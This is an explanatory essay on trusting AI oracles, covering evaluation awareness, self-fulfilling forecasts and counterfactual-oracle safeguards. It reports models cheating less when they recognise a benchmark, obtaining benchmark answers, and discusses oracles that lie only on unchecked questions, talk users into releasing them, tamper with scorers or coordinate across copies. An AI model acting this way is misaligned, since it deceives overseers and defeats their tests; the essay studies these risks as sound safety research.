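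So a test can make a model look worse than it is. More worryingly, it can also make a model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little across most of peralice's other traps, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a benchmark made of obvious traps would make Fable 5.2 look less prone to cheating than it is.

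Other researchers have changed the model's internals instead of its instructions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that its suspicion had been improving its test results. But such changes can also damage a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions of this type sometimes made a model return empty answers.

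*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several other studies. In one, by Knecht and colleagues, models that said they were in a test behaved much the same as those that didn't. In another, by Nayan and colleagues, recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. Measuring only how often a model suspects a test therefore doesn't show how that suspicion affects its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. The report links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, but does not state whether the choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much.

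Most of this research concerns conduct, such as cheating or ignoring a restriction. It does not show that any model answers scientific questions truthfully in tests and falsely elsewhere. A bare protein sequence also contains few clues that it comes from a test. However, a deceptive oracle would not need to recognise tests. It could give false answers only to questions that people seem unable to check, and it would then have a perfect record in every blind challenge.

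Recognising a test can also help a model find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Claude identified the benchmark and obtained its answers, so its score no longer measured how well it could find the information by itself.

### Making tested and untested questions alike

The simplest way to remove the clues is to choose the test questions after the oracle has answered. A user could ask it 1,000 real questions, store the answers and then pick 60 at random for a laboratory to check. There are no test questions to recognise when the oracle answers, and the random choice ensures that the 60 represent the rest. The method works only if the laboratory can check whichever questions are picked. If it has to skip the hardest ones, the oracle's errors on those can go unnoticed.

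*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, takes a related approach to testing new models. The researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details and have the new model continue them, so the test closely resembles what the new model will encounter after its release. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data, because the conversations are private. The model's own developers are therefore best placed to build a realistic test, but they have an interest in the result.

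*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that better measurement does not fully solve the problem. Researchers could try to measure how realistic a test seems to a model, but they would need to know how the model behaves in real use to confirm that the measure works. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment for a similar reason: the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

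### Confidence estimates for single answers

Users can learn more about a single answer from a track record if the answerer also states how confident it is each time. Suppose a program is right on 90% of questions, marking half its answers as 99% certain and the other half as 81% certain, and blind tests confirm both figures. A user who gets an answer from the first group can rely on it much more than the overall average suggests. The test has to be larger, though, because each group needs its own sample. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 correct answers in a row to show that the "99%" answers are wrong no more than 1% of the time.

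AlphaFold2 gives every amino acid in a model a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It is the program's prediction of the model's LDDT, which measures how accurately the model reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. CASP tests such estimates blind, as it does the predicted structures.

The CASP16 organisers asked entrants to pick the five most accurate of the MassiveFold models for each target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues measured each method's loss, the difference in LDDT between the best model in the set and the one the method ranked first. LDDT here runs from 0 to 1, so a method whose top-ranked model scores 0.83 when the best scores 0.85 has a loss of 0.02. They used 24 single-protein targets on which the models differed enough for the choice to matter.

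| Method | What it judged | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2's own estimates | Whole single-chain models | About 0.02 |
| Best independent methods | Whole single-chain models | About 0.05 |
| Simple consensus of all submitted models | Contacts between chains | About 0.1 |

The last row comes from a separate test on complexes and uses a different score, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The best entrant in that test, ModFOLDdock2, did slightly worse than the consensus, which chose the model that agreed best with all the others. A consensus needs hundreds of models to compare, so it is little help to a biologist who has only a few.

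These results show that the estimates are good at picking the best of many models, but not that the best model is accurate. If every model of a protein is poor, a method can choose the least bad one and have a loss of zero. The figures are also medians, so half the targets had a larger loss.

Good estimates would be especially useful for drug-like molecules. For almost all such targets in CASP16, at least one group placed the molecule accurately, but most individual methods failed on many of them. For one compound bound to the enzyme autotaxin, AlphaFold3 predicted a poor position and another group predicted a much better one. A chemist could benefit from running several programs, but only with a reliable way to tell which had succeeded.

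### The astrovirus spike

A confidence score can also show which parts of a single answer to use. Human astrovirus VA1 has caused fatal brain infections in people with weakened immune systems. In *Structure and antigenicity of the divergent human astrovirus VA1 capsid spike*, Ghosh, Delgado-Cunningham and colleagues (2024) set out to determine the structure of the spike that the virus probably uses to attach to cells. They had 2.73 Å X-ray data but no phases, a problem that had also held up work on T1100. None of the predicted models they tried fit the data, including an AlphaFold2 model made for CASP15.

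The team then deleted the amino acids with the lowest pLDDT scores, a few at a time. When they had removed about 20% of the model, all of it scoring below 55, the rest fitted convincingly and they could solve the structure. The finished structure matched AlphaFold2's model fairly well in the core strands and helices but differed significantly in the loops. The model had been unusable as a whole, but its confidence scores helped the team find the part that was good enough to use.

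The team could check those scores against X-ray data, which AlphaFold2 could not have influenced. They kept deleting parts of the model until the rest fitted the data. The structure also helped them design a shorter version of the protein that bacteria could produce, and they used the same approach to obtain a much sharper structure, at 1.46 Å, of the spike from another strain. Someone who has only a model and its confidence scores cannot make these checks. For that person, a score below 55 is a good reason for doubt, but how far to trust a high score depends on how accurate such scores have been for similar proteins.

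### When the answerer has a reason to mislead

AlphaFold2 probably estimates the accuracy of its own models better than outsiders do because it can use information that the finished coordinates do not contain, such as how strongly the related sequences indicated one shape. It also has nothing to gain from a user believing a wrong model. A strategic answerer, one that chooses its answers for their effect on people, might know even more about its own errors. But it would choose its confidence figure for the same purpose, so it would report high confidence in a falsehood that it wanted people to accept.

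A good record of confidence estimates does not prevent this. Suppose an oracle marks 1,000 answers as 99% certain, and 990 of them are true. Its confidence is perfectly accurate on average, whether the ten false answers are random mistakes or lies about the ten questions that matter most to it. A random check of 60 answers would miss all ten false ones more than half the time.

Scoring rules don't solve the problem either. The Brier score rewards honesty only on questions that somebody eventually scores. If an oracle can tell that nobody will check an answer, the score gives it no reason to answer honestly.

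An estimate from a separate program is safer in this respect, even if it is less accurate. Some of the more successful entrants in CASP16's test would offer little protection, because they used AlphaFold2's own scores with few or no changes. VifChartreuse instead scored how the parts of a model pack together in space. Its median loss was about 0.03 higher than that of AlphaFold2's own estimates, a difference small enough to accept if the user has reason to distrust the answerer. A separate program can still share the answerer's mistakes if both were trained on the same structures, and a strategic answerer that knew which program the user relied on could design a false answer to pass it.

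## When an answer changes the outcome it predicts

An oracle with no aims of its own may still mislead people if it is rewarded for accuracy and its answers can change events, because it can be accurate by bringing about whatever it predicted. Most blind challenges avoid this problem through their choice of subject. A protein folds the same way whatever entrants submit, even if a good model sometimes helps experimenters work out the structure. But depositors who read that a bank may fail can rush to take out their money, and voters who believe an election is lost may stay at home. A forecast that a research programme will fail can lead funders to stop supporting it, which causes it to fail.

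*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, a 2026 paper, cites the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who argued that the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. Anyone who then tested the formula against market prices would have found good agreement, partly because traders were using it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

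*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the real probability becomes

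q = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The expected Brier score, for which lower is better, is q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all make themselves true. A newspaper that always published 90% would have a perfectly calibrated record over many such banks, as would one that always published 10%. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal that the first newspaper was causing bank runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes a similar, more general point that predictors can shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from what happens.

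The Brier score doesn't favour the better outcome either, since forecasts of 10% and 90% score the same. The forecast with the best score in the table, 100%, is inaccurate. The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty treats q(1 − q) as fixed, but here the forecaster can reduce it by making the outcome more certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty, there are situations in which an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only accurate one. With two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can keep the error small if the forecast's influence is limited, but it has to make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

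Suppose the newspaper instead corrects its forecast after each round to match how often runs occurred. If it starts at 50%, the next forecast is 47.6%, and later ones fall towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the next is 71.8%, and later ones rise towards 90%. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast that no longer needs such correction performatively stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the range of situations in which standard learning methods reach stability. A stable forecast is accurate, but whether the frequency of runs moves towards 10% or 90% still depends on the newspaper's first forecast.

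Developers usually train models on past events, which the model's answers cannot have affected. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggests several ways a model could still come to exploit its influence on the outcomes it predicts. It might search through possible answers for the one with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever of many models had the best record after release. A model trained only on history might also start to take its influence into account once people were reading its answers. These routes are theoretical, and Hudson's experiments use a toy environment.

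### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. They assume an oracle clever enough to talk its users into releasing it, and try to remove any reward for doing so:

1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
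3. If the draw does not hide the answer, the oracle gets zero reward and is shut down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody reads it. An automatic system waits for the true result and scores the answer against it.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)².

Suppose the share price will average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, if investors see no forecast or a forecast of 50. If a trusted oracle forecasts zero, investors panic and the price falls to zero. The draw hides 1% of the oracle's answers from investors.

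| Answer | Average reward if the oracle is scored after people read the answer | Average reward if it is scored only on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −100 | 0.01 × (−100) = −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 × (−2,600) = −26 |

Under ordinary scoring, a forecast of zero that ruins the company earns the highest possible reward. Under the hiding rule, zero is a bad answer, because the forecast is scored only when it is hidden, and the company then carries on as usual. The 1% multiplies every reward equally, so it does not affect which answer is best. The best answer is the average value of F when nobody reads the forecast.

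A hidden answer resembles a sealed CASP prediction, since the answerer commits to it and someone else later compares it with the true result. But CASP mainly hides the structure from the entrants, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke hide the answer from everyone who could act on it. The draw that decides whether to hide the answer also comes after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot tell whether it is being tested unless it can predict the draw, as Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

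The design does not depend on rewards. Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it also works for a program that simply predicts the next item in a sequence.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but has them approve a short list in advance, from which the oracle must choose. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. A one-word answer gives the oracle almost no room to argue persuasively for its own release or hide instructions, as it might in a long report.

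The list offers little protection against self-fulfilling answers. A trusted oracle that answers "yes" when asked whether a bank run will happen may still start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. They consider the design most dangerous when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

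Short answers that seem safe separately can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose people judge any message of up to five bits (32 possible answers) to be safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle trying to maximize its total reward over many questions could do the same, so each reward must depend on only one answer.

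### What hiding costs

If the draw hides 1% of answers, an oracle that answers 1,000 questions gets about ten scored cases to learn from, and the people who asked those questions don't see the answers. By the rule of three, showing that its error rate is below 1% would take about 30,000 questions, even if every hidden answer were correct. Rubi and Johannes list this expense and delay among the design's drawbacks in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*.

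A participant in the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* warned that the zero rewards on the other questions could confuse the learning process. Another replied that developers could skip updating the oracle after those questions. They could also train it on past events first and use the hidden answers to keep it up to date.

Training on historical data takes far fewer resources, but it weakens the safeguard. Rubi and Johannes point out that these data contain no cases in which the oracle's answer affected the outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence could therefore do as well in this training as one that would exploit it. The oracle that ignores its influence would do better only in the hidden cases that followed.

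*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden from people only in the world model that the system uses to choose its answers. People can then read every real answer, but they have to trust the model's prediction of what would happen if they did not.

### Forecasts for a world that did not read them

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their first design on 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network to predict each company's profit and updated it only on hidden answers. When people read a forecast, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

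For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to answer 6. Once people read this, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only published forecast that would come true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The hiding rule therefore removes the reward for manipulation, but the forecast is wrong whenever people react to it. One reply in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* is that these accidental effects will hopefully be small, because the oracle is not trying to produce them. Small effects are more plausible for a forecast read by one firm than for one that moves a market.

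A warning can be useful precisely because people act on it and make it false. Suppose an oracle says that a dam will fail, so engineers repair it and it holds. A rule that scored published answers would penalise the oracle for this warning. The hiding rule scores the warning only if nobody read it, in which case the dam fails and the oracle is right. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* similarly notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out to be false once they act.

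### Other oracles and later copies

Hiding one answer doesn't help much if people can get a similar one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users from asking a second oracle the question after the first one's answer is hidden. Rubi and Johannes expect this rule to be hard to keep, because the users wanted the answer and could rephrase the question.

They also imagine two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, each asking its own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle is scored only when its own answer is hidden, but people can then still read the other's. In the profit example, suppose two oracles with separate 1% draws forecast the company that would have earned 6. When one oracle's answer is hidden, there is a 99% chance that people read the other's. If both give the same forecast x, it is accurate in the scored cases when

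x = 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

which gives x ≈ 10.4. The two oracles together have almost restored the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, although each follows the hiding rule perfectly. A comment on Dai's post suggests a remedy, which is for everyone to use the same random draw so that all the answers disappear at once. Both forecasts would then return to 6, but rival companies would have to coordinate their draws and accept losing their answers together.

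Influence can also pass backwards through a series of questions. In *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for safe and useful questions to ask these oracles, one entrant proposed asking an oracle to predict the message its users would want to send back to themselves from a week in the future. If those future users were relying on another such message, information could travel back many weeks. The entrant worried that a hostile AI built at the far end of the chain could use the messages to influence people long before the AI existed. The discussion produced a partial fix, which was to stop using oracles after a hidden answer until its question is settled, and to compensate the users with "erasure insurance". This breaks long chains, but a hostile AI that arose before the question was settled could still send a message back one step.

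An oracle whose goals include the success of its later copies poses a further risk. Its own reward is settled before anyone reads its answer, but it could still advance those goals by persuading readers to treat its successors well. The safeguard works only if the oracle's goals don't extend beyond the current question. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training may well produce an oracle with goals this limited, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

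### Influence by other routes

Alex Turner objected, in reply to Dai, that the automatic scorer is a physical machine, so an oracle might improve its score by tampering with the machine instead of answering well. Dai answered that the scorer only has to store the answer and later measure its distance from the true result, so it can be very simple and leave much less to attack than a human reader does. Dai also acknowledged the deeper problem that an oracle whose goal is accuracy and one whose goal is a high recorded score behave identically until the second has a chance to tamper, so good results on hidden questions cannot distinguish them.

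Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers and that the scorer is secure. Under these assumptions, their rule removes one reason for the oracle to manipulate readers. The rule includes no check of the answers themselves, so an accidentally harmful answer would still reach readers.

### Later proposals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Users could ask it how probable an event would be if its answer had no influence, so the answer would not actually have to be hidden. A second copy of the system would judge whether revealing the answer might cause harm. But if the assumption of no influence contradicts the system's training data, any probability could appear valid.

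*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea for forecasts that account for their own influence. When several forecasts would each come true if made, a separate component chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, it could choose 10% over 90%. This clearly improves on choosing by accuracy score. But somebody has to write the criteria, and Rubi and Johannes argue that asking for the forecast that is "better" for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, which oracles were meant to avoid.

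Hudson addresses a different case, in which people ask for a forecast of what would happen under each option before choosing one. Suppose a manager is choosing between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. A common rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses A and the forecaster's average score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely puts A's chance at 20%, the manager chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

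Hudson's remedy is to ask two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, both get zero. If both put A at 20%, either can gain by telling the truth. The manager would then act on the more favourable forecast and choose A, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.22 on average. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the manager towards a more predictable plan, because that raises both scores equally. But the main proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and two AI models trained on the same data could share the same mistake.

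### Which questions sealing can serve

An answer has to be scorable when nobody has read it and still be useful to its readers. How well an answer can do both varies widely from question to question.

| Question | Can people score a hidden answer? | Is the answer useful once they read it? |
|---|---|---|
| What shape is this protein? | Yes | Yes, and reading it cannot change the shape |
| Will this dam fail if nobody is warned? | Yes | Yes, as a warning |
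| What would experts write about this problem? | Yes, if they then do the work | Yes, it saves them the work |
| What will this company earn after we publish the forecast? | No, hiding changes the question | Only if publication has little effect |
| Will this medical treatment work? | Only if doctors test it anyway | Yes |
| Which of these projects should we fund? | Rarely | Only if someone acts on it |

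According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to ask it what people would have achieved had they done some difficult work themselves. Dai, who won the prize for this oracle, proposed asking it for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a research website, during some future period. If the answer stayed hidden, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would measure how closely the oracle's versions resembled them. The method could save researchers a great deal of time, but it rewards the oracle for matching what people would have produced, so it is a poor way to get answers that people couldn't produce themselves.

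Funding advice is harder to score, because nobody acts on a hidden recommendation and so there is no project to measure. In Armstrong's workaround, the funder promises to support two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them if the answer is hidden. The oracle names the team it expects to do best in such comparisons. With 20 teams and a 1% chance of hiding the answer, the recommended team would be in a scored comparison about once in 1,000 questions. With a million teams, one of Armstrong's examples, that would happen about once in 50 million questions.

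The low-bandwidth oracle gets a score every time it answers. The funder supports the team the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle if the recommended team does better. But the recommendation itself may attract staff and money to that team, and judges who know about it may score the team more generously. Keeping the recommendation secret from everyone except the funder would reduce both effects, though the funder could still treat the two teams differently.
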